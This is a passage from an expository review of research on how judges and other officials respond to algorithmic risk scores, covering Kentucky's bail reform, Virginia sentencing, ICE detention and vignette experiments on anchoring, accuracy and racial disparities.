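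Albright first compared low- and moderate-risk defendants, whom judges were newly advised to release without money bail, with high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation. The share of decisions without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points in the first group, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise in the high-risk group. The increase appeared at every score from 0 to 13 and ranged from 10 to 20 percentage points. Judges still required money from more than half of the defendants they had been advised to release without it.

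This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the reform. Albright found no sign that their trends diverged before it, but she had less than three months of earlier data to check.

Her other comparison is narrower, between defendants just below and just above the cutoff for high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after the reform the judge heard "moderate" and a recommendation for the first, and "high" with no recommendation for the second. Defendants just below the cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. The recommendation can't explain all of that difference, because the label changes at the same point, and the share of defendants with prior felony convictions jumps there from about 40% to about 60%.

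The label and the felony records already differed at the cutoff before the reform, when there was no recommendation. The gap in how often judges waived money bail was then 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 percentage points for the recommendation. Economists call this method difference-in-discontinuities. Judges waived money bail for 16% of defendants with a risk score of 14, so 6.2 percentage points is an increase of about 40%.

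A remaining problem is that some judges may not have asked for the risk level before the reform, so the label was also new to them. Albright estimated how many by looking at the lower cutoff, between 5 and 6 points, where the label changes from "low" to "moderate" but the recommendation stays the same.

| Cutoff | What changes at the cutoff | Gap before the reform | Gap after the reform | Difference |
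|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or 6 points | The label | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points, not statistically significant |
| 13 or 14 points | The label, felony records and, after the reform, the recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If every judge had used the levels all along, the gap at the lower cutoff should have stayed the same. It was 7.9 points at first, 80% of its later size of 9.9, which suggests that judges had used the levels in about 80% of cases. The other 20% explain part of the 6.2 points. At the upper cutoff, the effect of the label is at most 6.5 ÷ 0.80 = 8.1 points, so the other 20% of cases explain at most 20% of that, or 1.6 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation itself, an increase of 30% to 40%.

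The real uncertainty is wider than this range, which was calculated as if each gap in the table were exact, although the gaps from before the reform come from a few months of cases. The calculation also depends on judges having used the levels equally often at both cutoffs. For defendants with 13 points, Albright's first comparison gave an effect of 10.1 points, well above the range. The evidence that the recommendation changed decisions is much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of the size of the change.

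A simpler check supports it. About 7% of the cases were misdemeanor arrests of people with no points on the risk score. Judges learn nothing new when they are told such a person is "low risk", because the officer on the phone has no missed court dates, convictions or pending cases to report. Judges still waived money bail more often for these people after the reform, by about 15 percentage points from a base of 66%, and new information about their risk can't explain that rise.

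### What judges did with the label

Judges waived money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants just inside the low-risk group than for those just inside the moderate-risk group, although their scores differed by a single point. Moderate-risk defendants are riskier on average, so it was reasonable for judges to treat the groups differently. But a judge who hears only "moderate" can't tell that a defendant was one point from "low", and so treats him like a typical member of the group.

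Small errors in the points can therefore matter a lot. The formula adds two points if the officer can't verify that the defendant has lived at a local address for the past year. Someone who otherwise has 4 points becomes moderate risk if his landlord doesn't answer the phone. If Albright's estimate holds for him, his chance of avoiding money bail falls by about 10 percentage points, and the judge isn't shown the point total, which might prompt a second look.

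Kentucky judges did add some knowledge of their own to the label. Within the low group, they waived money bail less often as the points rose, even though they never heard the points. Within the moderate group, they treated people with 6 points much like people with 13. Albright suggests that the low group was easier to sort because a clean record is obvious over the phone, whereas a record with several entries takes longer to describe and is harder to assess.

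### Blame as a reason to follow a recommendation

Albright thinks the recommendation changed the consequences of a mistake for the judge. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but not when she jails someone who would have come to court and stayed out of trouble. A judge who worries about her reputation will therefore lean toward money bail. After the reform, she could point out that the legislature had recommended release.

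Albright puts this into a model. As a hypothetical example, suppose money bail would keep a defendant in jail half the time, and the judge receives 1 unit of criticism if he is detained. If she releases him without money bail and he commits misconduct, she receives 5. She then expects 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 units of criticism from requiring money bail and 5 times the risk of misconduct from releasing him without it, so she requires money bail whenever the risk is above 10%. If the recommendation halves the criticism for a bad release, from 5 to 2.5, her threshold doubles to 20%. She now releases a defendant with a 15% risk without money bail, although she thinks he is as risky as before.

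Outside the model, the evidence for this mechanism is anecdotal. Albright mentions New York judges who said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. People can also blame a judge or prosecutor who departs from a score. A Milwaukee district attorney faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, and part of the complaint was that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment.

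In a 2022 model by Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess, a recommendation can change what an official wants as well as what the official believes. Albright draws on this model to argue that recommendations can bring officials into line with policymakers who weigh mistakes differently. Kentucky's legislators thought judges were too quick to require money bail, and the recommendation gave judges a reason to require it less often.

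The same pressure applies when the recommendation is wrong for a particular person. A judge who notices a threat in the police report that the formula missed may still follow a recommendation to release the defendant, because she can share the blame if she follows it and will take all of it if she doesn't. Unlike a judge misled by anchoring or automation bias, she has judged the case correctly, so training her to be skeptical of the score would not help. Green worried that an agency can blame the official who made the final decision. If Albright is right, the official can also blame the agency, and perhaps nobody will take responsibility when a bad decision harms a defendant.

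### Why few more people got out of jail

Decisions without money bail rose by 50% but releases rose by only four percentage points, because many people pay the bail that judges set and go home.

Before the reform, about 31 of every 100 low- or moderate-risk defendants did not have to pay money bail, and 63 were released before trial. So of the 69 who had to pay, about 32 got out and 37 stayed in jail. After the reform, judges waived money bail for about 15 more of every 100. If those 15 had been typical of defendants with money bail, about eight of them would otherwise have stayed in jail, and the release rate would have risen by eight points.

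It rose by only four. Judges may have mostly waived money bail for people who could have paid it, such as those whose bail would have been small. The calculation is rough because the two sets of figures come from different samples. Albright studied only first bail decisions and left out some charges. Still, it shows how a researcher who studied only bail decisions and one who studied only the jail could reach opposite conclusions about the same reform.

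A bail decision can keep a person who can't pay in jail until trial. McKay describes Keith White, whom police in Fayette County arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White did not have, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

Stevenson and Doleac point to New Jersey, where the jail population fell sharply after a reform that included risk scores. New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and both governors of that period supported the reform, whereas Kentucky's judges are elected. That fits the idea that judges respond to whoever can punish them for a mistake. But New Jersey overhauled its whole bail system at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of appointing judges rather than electing them.

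### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia's score applies later, when a judge sentences someone convicted of a felony. The state had lengthened sentences for violent offenders and required people with felony convictions to serve at least 85% of their terms. Legislators feared that prisons would overflow, so they asked the state's sentencing commission for a tool to identify the lowest-risk 25% of nonviolent offenders, whom judges could then divert from jail or prison. Courts adopted the tool statewide in 2002.

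The tool covers people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offenses for whom the sentencing guidelines recommend jail or prison. Anyone with a current or past violent conviction is ineligible. Diversion means probation or another sanction in the community, though for someone facing prison it can also mean a shorter term in jail.

Judges responded to the score, according to the 2019 version of Stevenson and Doleac's study, giving longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to defendants with lower scores. But the published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), finds no detectable reduction in incarceration or gain in public safety. The 2018 brief reports that 81% of eligible offenders went to jail or prison before the tool and 82% after it, and that judges diverted 34% before and 33% after.

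The total did not fall partly because longer sentences for some people offset shorter ones for others. Diversion also does not always keep a person out of custody. Since 81% and 34% add up to 115%, at least 15 of every 100 eligible offenders must have counted as both diverted and incarcerated, presumably because they went to jail instead of prison. In such cases, a judge who follows the tool shortens the sentence without changing the incarceration rate.

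Virginia judges often did not follow the tool's recommendations for diversion. The median judge diverted about 40% of the people recommended for it, not much above the 33% rate for all eligible offenders. The strictest judges diverted about 20% and the most lenient almost 70%. Some judges may have had no local alternative to jail, but diversion rates were also low in many of Virginia's most populous counties. *Judging Risk*, by Garrett and Monahan, likewise found that Virginia judges used the tool very unevenly, and that the judges surveyed disagreed about whether risk scores belong in sentencing at all.

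Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status and employment all predicted departures from the recommendations toward leniency, and that Black defendants got longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied. Judges were more lenient with young people, who get worse scores because they reoffend more often than older people. A judge may know this and still think that a 20-year-old deserves less punishment. Stevenson and Doleac read the departures as a sign that judges had aims other than preventing crime. The longer sentences for Black defendants are harder to defend as a difference in aims, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suspect bias. In Kentucky, the recommendation widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores, according to Albright (2023), an earlier draft of Albright's paper.

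Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the diversion recommendations. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to jail or prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. They assumed that people whom judges locked up would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges locked up the riskier people within each score, the increase in reoffending would have been larger than the simulation found.

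The score's influence on Virginia judges also faded over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take this as reassurance that judges do not develop automation bias as they get used to a tool, and it does support that view, at least where the judge has time to read a full sentencing file. It is unclear why the influence faded. Judges may have learned that the score added little information, or gone back to old habits once the reform was no longer new. Either way, an agency that evaluates a score only in its first year may see a larger effect than it will get later.

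### Recommendations that disappear or contain mistakes

The reforms in Kentucky and Virginia added recommendations, whereas US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed one. ICE decides whether to detain people while their immigration cases proceed, and its software used to recommend release for some of them. Albright reports that a 2024 study by David Hausman found that release rates fell by 50% after the software stopped doing so.

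The fall is as large as Kentucky's rise, as one would expect if officials use a recommendation to protect themselves from blame. However, ICE changed its risk predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not separate the two effects. Unlike Kentucky's judges, ICE officers do not face voters, and when their own agency stops recommending release, they may take it as an instruction to detain more people. The drop could then come from obedience as easily as from fear of blame.

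None of these changes shows what happens when the advice is wrong. The best evidence on that comes from the miscalculated Maryland worksheets that Bushway and colleagues studied. When judges agree with a recommendation, researchers usually can't tell whether it influenced them, because the judges and the people who wrote the guidelines may simply think alike. An arithmetic mistake changes the recommendation without changing anything about the crime or the defendant, so researchers can isolate the recommendation's influence.

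In Maryland, clerks' mistakes in recommended sentences changed the sentences judges gave, whether the recommendation was too high or too low, so some judges passed a clerk's error on to the defendant. Suppose two men commit similar assaults and have similar records, and the correct recommendation for both is 24 months, but a clerk mistakenly records 30 for one of them. If judges worked out the right sentence for themselves, the two men would get about the same time.

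The Maryland results are the most direct evidence from real courts that officials pass on errors, but a miscalculated worksheet differs somewhat from a mistaken risk score. A judge could in principle have caught a worksheet error by redoing the sum. A risk score can be wrong about a person even when the arithmetic is correct, and the judge then needs outside knowledge to notice. Judges who miss arithmetic errors may well miss these harder ones too. But a judge who never thinks to check the arithmetic may still consider a defendant's new job, so the results don't establish how often judges overlook a score's mistakes about a person.

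### Pooled results across courts

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also give the pooled estimates from the 2019 meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues. The odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk score than without one (odds ratio 0.63), and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower (odds ratio 0.85). If 40% of defendants would have been incarcerated without a score, the share with one would be about 30%. If 30% would have reoffended without a score, the share with one would be about 27%.

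In Kentucky, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who stayed in jail fell at most from 37% to 33%, an odds ratio of about 0.84. That is far less than a fall from 40% to 30%, which would be substantial. In Virginia, incarceration rose by one percentage point, an odds ratio of about 1.07. These are simple before-and-after figures, but they come from whole states.

The pooled figure is probably too high. Viljoen and colleagues rated the overall strength of the evidence as low because so many of the studies were at serious risk of bias. Such bias could arise in Kentucky, for example, if a researcher compared the state's jails before and after June 2011 and credited the risk score with the effects of a law that also changed whom the police arrested.

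### Information, anchoring or blame

A judge may move toward a recommendation because they learned something from it, because it anchored them, or because they want someone to share the blame. Each reason calls for a different remedy. If judges learn from the score, making it more accurate will improve their decisions. If they are anchored by it, the court could have them make a provisional decision before they see it. If they fear blame, the court could protect judges who depart from a recommendation for a good reason.

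Information can't fully explain the response in Kentucky, since the recommendation changed decisions about people whose low risk was already obvious. It probably explains part of the response to the labels, which gave judges some information about defendants with longer records. A better test would give judges scores of differing quality and tell them which were weaker. Judges who respond to information should move less toward the weaker scores, while anchored judges should move about as far toward either kind.

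Anchoring could explain the Maryland mistakes, but so could judges assuming the worksheet is right and treating it as information. To separate the two explanations, a researcher needs a number that judges know is meaningless, like the loaded dice in the experiment on shoplifting sentences, and no court would put one in a real file. A court could instead vary when judges see the score. Anchoring is the likely explanation if judges who see the score at the start end up closer to it than its accuracy warrants, while judges who first write down a tentative decision do not.

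If fear of blame drives judges, a recommendation in the public record should move them more than one that only they can see. A court could test this by randomizing which recommendations become public, and every judge would still see them. Elections offer another test, since Stevenson and Doleac note that judges sentence more harshly as re-election approaches. In Kentucky, a researcher could check whether the recommendation mattered more in the months before a judge faced voters, using high-risk defendants to account for any general shift toward harshness. Albright also cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Fear of publicity could explain this, but so could greater worry about crime after news of the arrest.

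Kentucky's data also pose a problem for the blame explanation. In percentage points, the recommendation had about as much effect on people with no risk factors as on everyone else. Judges have the least to fear from releasing people with no risk factors, so one might expect the recommendation to affect those decisions least. Albright argues instead that a change in the consequences of mistakes should affect decisions at every level of risk. But the pattern would also arise if judges thought they should do what the legislature asked, or if requiring money had been a habit that the new question on the phone call interrupted. Confidential recommendations would help test these explanations too, because judges who follow the law out of duty, or who had required money only out of habit, should respond to them as much as to public ones.

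## Experiments with simulated cases

Kentucky's reform changed several things at once, and nobody could see what a judge would have decided about the same defendant without the recommendation. Researchers can avoid both problems with a vignette experiment. They write short descriptions, or vignettes, from the files of real defendants whose later behavior is on record, and ask participants to estimate the risk or make the decision. A random half of the participants also see a score. Both halves judge the same defendants and differ only by chance, so a systematic difference in their answers must come from the score.

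### Weight of advice

Researchers usually measure how far people move toward a score with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

A participant who first puts a defendant's risk at 40%, then sees a score of 70% and settles on 55%, has moved 15 of the 30 points toward the score, so her weight of advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the score and 1 if she adopts it. The measure is misleading when the first estimate is already close to the score. A person who moves from 68% to 72% after seeing a score of 70% gets a weight of 2, although the estimate has barely changed. Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, therefore left out cases where the gap was five percentage points or less.

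A positive weight alone doesn't show bias. How far a person ought to move depends on how accurate she and the score are. If neither tends to be too high or too low, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the score is

(person's typical error)² / [(person's typical error)² + (score's typical error)²]

If a participant is typically off by 20 points and the score by 10, and their errors are unrelated, the best weight on the score is 400 / (400 + 100) = 0.8, so moving halfway toward it is too little. If their errors are positively correlated, she should move further. With a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, because her own estimate no longer adds anything. Most vignette experiments come close to that situation, since participants read more or less the same facts that the tool used. A judge who has also heard from two lawyers may have good reason to give the score less weight.

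### Altered scores

A researcher can separate anchoring from learning by changing the number while keeping the defendant the same. Participants should give no weight to a number they know is meaningless, such as a roll of the loaded dice in the shoplifting experiment.

Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) showed online workers 40 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked them to rate each defendant's risk. One group saw each defendant's COMPAS score lowered by three points, and the other saw it raised by three, with limits of 0 and 10. The average rating was 3.88 in the first group and 5.96 in the second. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so the 2.08-point difference in average ratings was at least a third of the difference in displayed scores. Vaccaro and Waldo's own index of this share, averaged over the defendants, was 57%.

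The paper calls this anchoring, but participants may simply have trusted the scores. They had no way of knowing that the scores were false, and the survey introduced COMPAS as software that predicts new crimes. The experiment does show that an error in the score affects people's estimates, and the defendant is no better off if the reason is trust rather than anchoring.

Vaccaro and Waldo also ran an experiment with the true scores. They divided 225 workers into three equal groups, who saw the profile alone, the profile with the COMPAS score, or the profile and score with a warning that the tool might overrate minority offenders. The warning followed language the Wisconsin Supreme Court called for in *Loomis*. The three groups were right 54.2%, 51.0% and 53.5% of the time, differences that could easily be due to chance. COMPAS was right 65% of the time.

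### Answering before seeing the score

Fogliato and colleagues tested for anchoring by varying when people saw the algorithm's risk estimate. Each of the 531 participants judged 40 people sentenced by Pennsylvania courts and received the estimate for the last 26. In 25 of those 26 cases, about half the participants saw the estimate together with the description. The others answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise their answer. If participants anchored on the estimate, the final answers of those who saw it at the start would have been closer to it.

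Instead, participants who had answered first ended up significantly closer to the tool's estimate, and the two groups were almost equally accurate. Perhaps a person who writes down 30% and then sees 60% pays more attention to the disagreement, or thinks they are expected to revise their answer.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) ran a similar comparison and found that participants predicted better when they answered before seeing the score. Asking judges for a tentative decision before showing them the score might therefore improve their decisions somewhat, but Fogliato's evidence suggests they wouldn't follow the score any less closely.

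A court could also show the score less often. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help the person deciding. In a large online experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with one that gave advice in the same way every time.

### Yes-or-no answers move less

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, asked 103 Americans, most of whom said they had served on a jury, to predict whether each of 50 Broward County defendants would commit a new crime within two years. After each answer, participants saw a computer program's prediction and a note that the program was correct for 68% of defendants, and could then change their answer. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers (7.6%), and their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%.

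The 7.6% understates how much people responded to the advice, because they had already agreed with the program in 3,692 cases. The advice reduced the remaining 1,458 disagreements by 290, or about 20%.

In the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, advice reduced disagreements by 26% (from 309 to 229) when the program predicted a new crime and the participant had not predicted one. It reduced them by 18% (from 1,149 to 939) when the program predicted no new crime and the participant had predicted one. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people responded more to advice that a defendant would stay out of trouble, because 260 of the changes went in that direction and 130 in the other. But participants had predicted new crimes much more often than the program, so they had many more such predictions to change.

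Participants in follow-up experiments did not rely more on the program when they were told after each case whether the defendant had reoffended, or when they were paid for correct predictions. They relied on it more only when they were paid to follow its advice. Each version had just 20 participants, so the experiments could have missed a moderate effect.

Fogliato and colleagues help explain why yes-or-no answers move so little. They asked participants for both a percentage risk of a new arrest and a yes-or-no prediction. Participants moved their percentages substantially toward the tool's but rarely changed their yes-or-no answers. They often predicted a new arrest for people whose risk they had put well below 50%. Overall, they predicted one for 59% of the offenders, while the tool predicted one for 30% and police had rearrested 42%. Court records contain only the decision, so a researcher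 using them can miss a considerable change in what the judge believes.

### Accuracy with and without a score

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran a widely cited experiment on how people use risk scores. They built a tool from federal data on felony defendants that used age, type of offense, missed court dates, prior arrests and prior convictions. It had an AUC of 0.67, about the same as the tools in use. The 554 participants, recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, each estimated the chance that each of 25 defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial.

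Green and Chen paid a bonus for accuracy. The reward for each prediction was 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome was 1 if the defendant missed court or was arrested and 0 otherwise. The false positive rate in the table treats a prediction above 50% as a false positive if the defendant did neither.

| Who made the prediction | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
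| Participants with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The tool alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

Participants who saw the risk score made more accurate predictions than those who did not, but their adjustments to the score left them less accurate than the score alone. Their ratings of the score's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on the cases they judged. More confident participants tended to make less accurate predictions.

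Someone who answered 50% for every defendant would have earned a reward of 0.75, almost as much as the unaided group. In the full dataset, 29.8% of released defendants missed court or were arrested. If the rate was the same among the 500 defendants in the experiment, someone who answered 30% every time would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than the assisted group. Much of what participants gained from the score may therefore have been a better sense of how common failure is overall, rather than a better ability to tell which defendants would fail.

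### Differences by race

Green and Chen also compared how people used the score for Black and white defendants. They calculated the score's influence much like the weight of advice, but from the average answers of the group that saw the score and the group that didn't, so nobody had to answer twice. The average influence was 0.61. When the score was lower than the unaided group's estimate, it had about the same influence for both races. When it was higher, participants raised their estimates more readily for Black defendants (an influence of 0.68) than for white defendants (0.54).

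Participants in Green and Chen's experiment rated defendants as riskier than the score did in 30% of predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these increases once Green and Chen accounted for criminal record. Participants added risk for prior arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the score had already counted, and Black defendants had more of these on average. A judge who reads a long record after seeing a high score could easily count the record twice in the same way.

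The vignette evidence on race is weaker than the number of citations to it suggests. Fogliato and colleagues looked for the racial gap in influence that Green and Chen had found, and did not find it. Their tool used race as an input and Green and Chen's did not, and the defendants came from different courts, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters. Green and Chen's confidence interval for the gap ran from 0.02 to 0.25, so the effect could also be small enough for a new experiment to miss.

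### When a score changes what matters

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) examines whether seeing a score makes people give more weight to risk relative to other considerations, such as the harm that jail does to a defendant.

A risk score may persuade a person that a defendant is riskier, or it may make her less willing to accept the same risk. These effects are hard to separate, because asking people for both an estimate and a decision would make them think about risk even if they never saw a score. Green and Chen instead assigned some participants to make only predictions and others to make only decisions, and tested both tasks with and without a score. They used the average prediction about a defendant as the risk that the decision-makers had presumably perceived. The experiments included 1,040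 participants on bail and 1,100 on government loans for home improvement.

In the bail cases, seeing the score made people's decisions depend more on perceived risk. The chance of detention fell by about 6 percentage points for a defendant whose perceived risk was 30%, and rose by about 9 for one at 60%. Detention fell overall, but more for white than for Black defendants. According to Green and Chen's simulations, this change in how people weighed risk widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percentage points, from 5.6 to 7.5.

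In the loan cases, participants without a score greatly overestimated the risk of default, and the score lowered their average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate still barely changed, at 22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it. In the simulations, rejections would have fallen to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates, but they were 23.2% once the change in how participants made decisions was included. That difference is the 8.3% reduction in government loans that Green and Chen report. They conclude that the score made people more averse to risk, and participants seem not to have noticed.

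The loan result has a simpler explanation. People who only had to approve or reject applicants may never have had a number like 38.5% in mind. If they rejected the fifth or so who looked worst, a score that lowered their estimate of every applicant's risk would barely change their decisions. Green and Chen's method would register this as greater aversion to risk. The bail result has a similar weakness. An average doesn't show how much people disagree, and a score that brought their estimates closer together would make decisions follow the average more closely even if nobody's priorities had changed. Green and Chen say their data rule out the possibility that the score merely made people more confident, but people can agree more without becoming more confident.

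### Professionals instead of crowd workers

The largest recent experiment with professionals comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 people who work in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany to make hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got a system designed to be fair, and others got a generic system that discriminated.

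The professionals followed both systems equally often. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, but nationality bias remained. According to EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary, human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

This result supports the view that officials pass on a score's errors, at least when the error is discrimination. Discrimination is a pattern across many applicants, so an official who gets one recommendation at a time may be unable to see it, however carefully she reads the file. The experiment provides little evidence about whether bankers would catch a different sort of error, such as a missed fact about a single applicant.

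Experiments that give risk scores to legal professionals are much less developed. Green and Chen describe one in which 83 law students made simulated sentencing decisions. The score lengthened the sentence for a high-risk defendant and shortened it for a low-risk one. In another, by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, 340 judges responded to a score differently depending on whether the defendant was rich or poor. Neither experiment could show whether the score changed participants' estimates of the risk or how much weight they gave it.

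*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a field experiment in college admissions whose design courts could also use. The experiment varied which of two equally defensible scores a reviewer saw, while the reviewer and the application stayed the same. Two models can be equally good overall and still disagree about a particular person, and the choice between them is then arbitrary. If the reviewer's decision changes with the score, it depends on that arbitrary choice. The design can test for this without showing reviewers false scores.

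### How far the results carry over

In a vignette experiment, participants usually have no information that the tool lacks. They don't hear from a defense lawyer about a new job, for example, or read about a threat in a police affidavit. Departing from the score therefore usually makes their predictions worse. Such experiments can show whether people copy a score or use it badly, but not whether officials correct it using information the tool lacks.

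Simulated cases may also overstate how well people judge risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that real judges must pick out the relevant facts from police reports, victim statements and unstructured clinical assessments, whereas a vignette supplies only facts that matter. They think laypeople's good performance in Dressel and Farid's well-known 2018 experiment owed much to feedback after every answer, which judges do not normally get.

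The participants also had little at stake. Fogliato and colleagues found that people spent a median of 10 seconds on each case, compared with the three to seven minutes of a Dane County bail hearing. They had already turned away roughly 900 of the 1,438 people who tried the survey, for failing a check on whether they were reading. People who decide this quickly might copy the score more than they would in a hearing, or they might guess carelessly and ignore it.

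Most participants also made predictions rather than decisions. Fogliato and colleagues compared their participants' predictions with real sentencing decisions in Pennsylvania and found that the judges also responded to the seriousness of the crime, which had little relation to the risk of a new arrest.

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues argue that laypeople make better subjects than judges for these experiments. Judges differ in their experience with scores, their caseloads and their attitudes to jail, and these differences could be mistaken for effects of the advice. But random assignment would deal with that if enough judges took part. The practical advantage of crowd workers is that they are numerous and cheap to hire.

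Green and Chen's better argument is that professionals share many of the same weaknesses. Judges show cognitive and racial biases much as laypeople do, and financial professionals are more prone than laypeople to some framing effects. Vaccaro and Waldo cite a 1987 experiment by Northcraft and Neale in which a house's asking price influenced estate agents' valuations nearly as much as those of business students. But Green and Chen also cite research in which experts used algorithmic forecasts less effectively than laypeople did. Vignettes are reasonable evidence that a certain mistake is possible but poor evidence of how often judges will make it.

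### What an experiment on sitting judges would need

The Dane County trial is the closest that an experiment with real cases has come so far to these simulations. Imai and colleagues (2020) used it to develop methods for such trials in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. They note that earlier estimates of how scores affect judges came from observational data or hypothetical vignettes. But the trial randomized only whether the commissioner saw a correctly calculated score. It could not show what he would have done with a false one, and a court can't ethically falsify scores in real cases to find out.

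An experiment could use recorded hearings instead, with the affidavit and both lawyers' arguments left in, so that judges had the private information they rely on. The defendants would have to be people whom a judge had released, because only their outcomes are known. Judges would see some cases without a score, some with the true score, and some with an altered one. Afterwards, the researchers would tell the judges which scores had been altered. In live cases, a court could follow the admissions experiment and randomize between two equally accurate scores.

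An experiment on how wrong scores affect judges would also need many judges. Suppose the score is wrong in 30% of cases, and seeing it raises judges' error rate in those cases from 40% to 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 385 wrong-score cases in each group, or about 1,280 cases of all kinds. Across both groups that is about 2,570 decisions, or 50 judges with about 50 cases each, and more if each judge's decisions resemble one another. The Dane County trial had 1,891 cases, and one commissioner heard most of them. Researchers could get by with fewer decisions if they included a larger share of wrong-score cases, but judges might then notice that the tool was poor and stop trusting it.

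The proportion of cases with a score also matters. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge whose response to recommendations depends on the design of the experiment. In one version, she becomes more responsive as she sees recommendations in more of her cases. In another, where detention space is limited, she follows them less often as the share of high-risk predictions rises. If judges behave as in the first version, a trial that shows the score in half of the cases may underestimate its effect in a court that shows it in all of them. Judges may also learn the tool's logic from the cases with scores and apply it to the rest, which would make the score look less influential than it is. Researchers could check for both problems by giving some judges a score in every case, others in half, and others in none.

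## When officials follow the score and when they do not

Experiments measure how far people move toward a score on average, so they can miss large differences between cases. If a judge follows the score for one kind of defendant and ignores it for another, the score's errors affect only the first group. This selective adherence can be unfair even when the score itself is fair.

### Equal errors in the score, unequal errors in court

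Suppose a court has two groups of 100 defendants. In each group, 40 people would miss court if released and 60 would come. An algorithm recommends detaining 30 of the 40 and, by mistake, 20 of the 60, so its error rates are the same for both groups. Judges then override half of the recommendations to detain in group A and a tenth of those in group B. The judges can't tell which recommendations are mistaken, so within each group their overrides release the same share of the people who would miss court as of the people who would come.

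| Of 100 people in each group | Recommendation followed mechanically | Group A after overrides | Group B after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailed, but would have come to court | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Released, and missed court | 10 | 25 | 13 |
| Total mistakes | 30 | 35 | 31 |

Judges needlessly jail 18 of the 60 reliable people in group B and 10 of the 60 in group A. The total number of mistakes is similar in both groups, but more of them harm defendants in group B, and more harm the court and the public in group A. An auditor who tested only the score would find no disparity.

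### Black and white defendants in Kentucky

Kentucky's 2011 reform recommended that judges waive money bail for every low- or moderate-risk defendant. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright 2019) examined 383,080 first bail decisions about men between July 2009 and June 2013. After the reform, judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants at the same risk level.

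Differences in charges, criminal records and other recorded facts explained little of the change in the gap between Black and white defendants. Albright then compared only defendants who came before the same judge in the same month. Among low-risk defendants, most of the change disappeared, so that part came from some judges responding to the reform more than others. Among moderate-risk defendants, the change remained, which suggests that individual judges treated Black and white defendants with the same risk label differently.

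The broad label may be part of the reason, because a judge who hears "moderate" can't tell where between 6 and 13 points the defendant falls. Black defendants in Kentucky have higher scores on average (6.4 points against 5.3), so a judge who assumes this may guess that a Black defendant is near the top of the range, which is unfair to one who has only 7 points. Albright cites theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on how simplified predictions give people a reason to consider group membership.

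A March 2024 draft of Albright's later paper compares defendants with the same number of points. Before the reform, judges waived money bail about equally often for white and Black defendants (31% and 30%). The recommendation raised the waiver rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and by 9.4 for Black defendants.

If judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would still have been 3.3 percentage points less likely to avoid money bail, because a larger share of them were in the high-risk group. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so about two-thirds of it came from judges departing from the recommendation.

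Most of the racial difference in gains came from judges responding differently to the reform. When Albright let the response vary by judge, the difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. More than half of Kentucky's counties have fewer than 5% Black defendants, while a handful have more than 30%. Among 114 judges with enough cases to compare, the average response was 15 points, and it was about 4 points smaller for judges whose caseloads had 10 percentage points more Black defendants.

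Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places expect the recommendation to give them less political cover. But the link between caseload and response is no longer statistically significant after controlling for whether the county is rural. City judges may respond less to legislators for other reasons, such as experience or a heavier docket.

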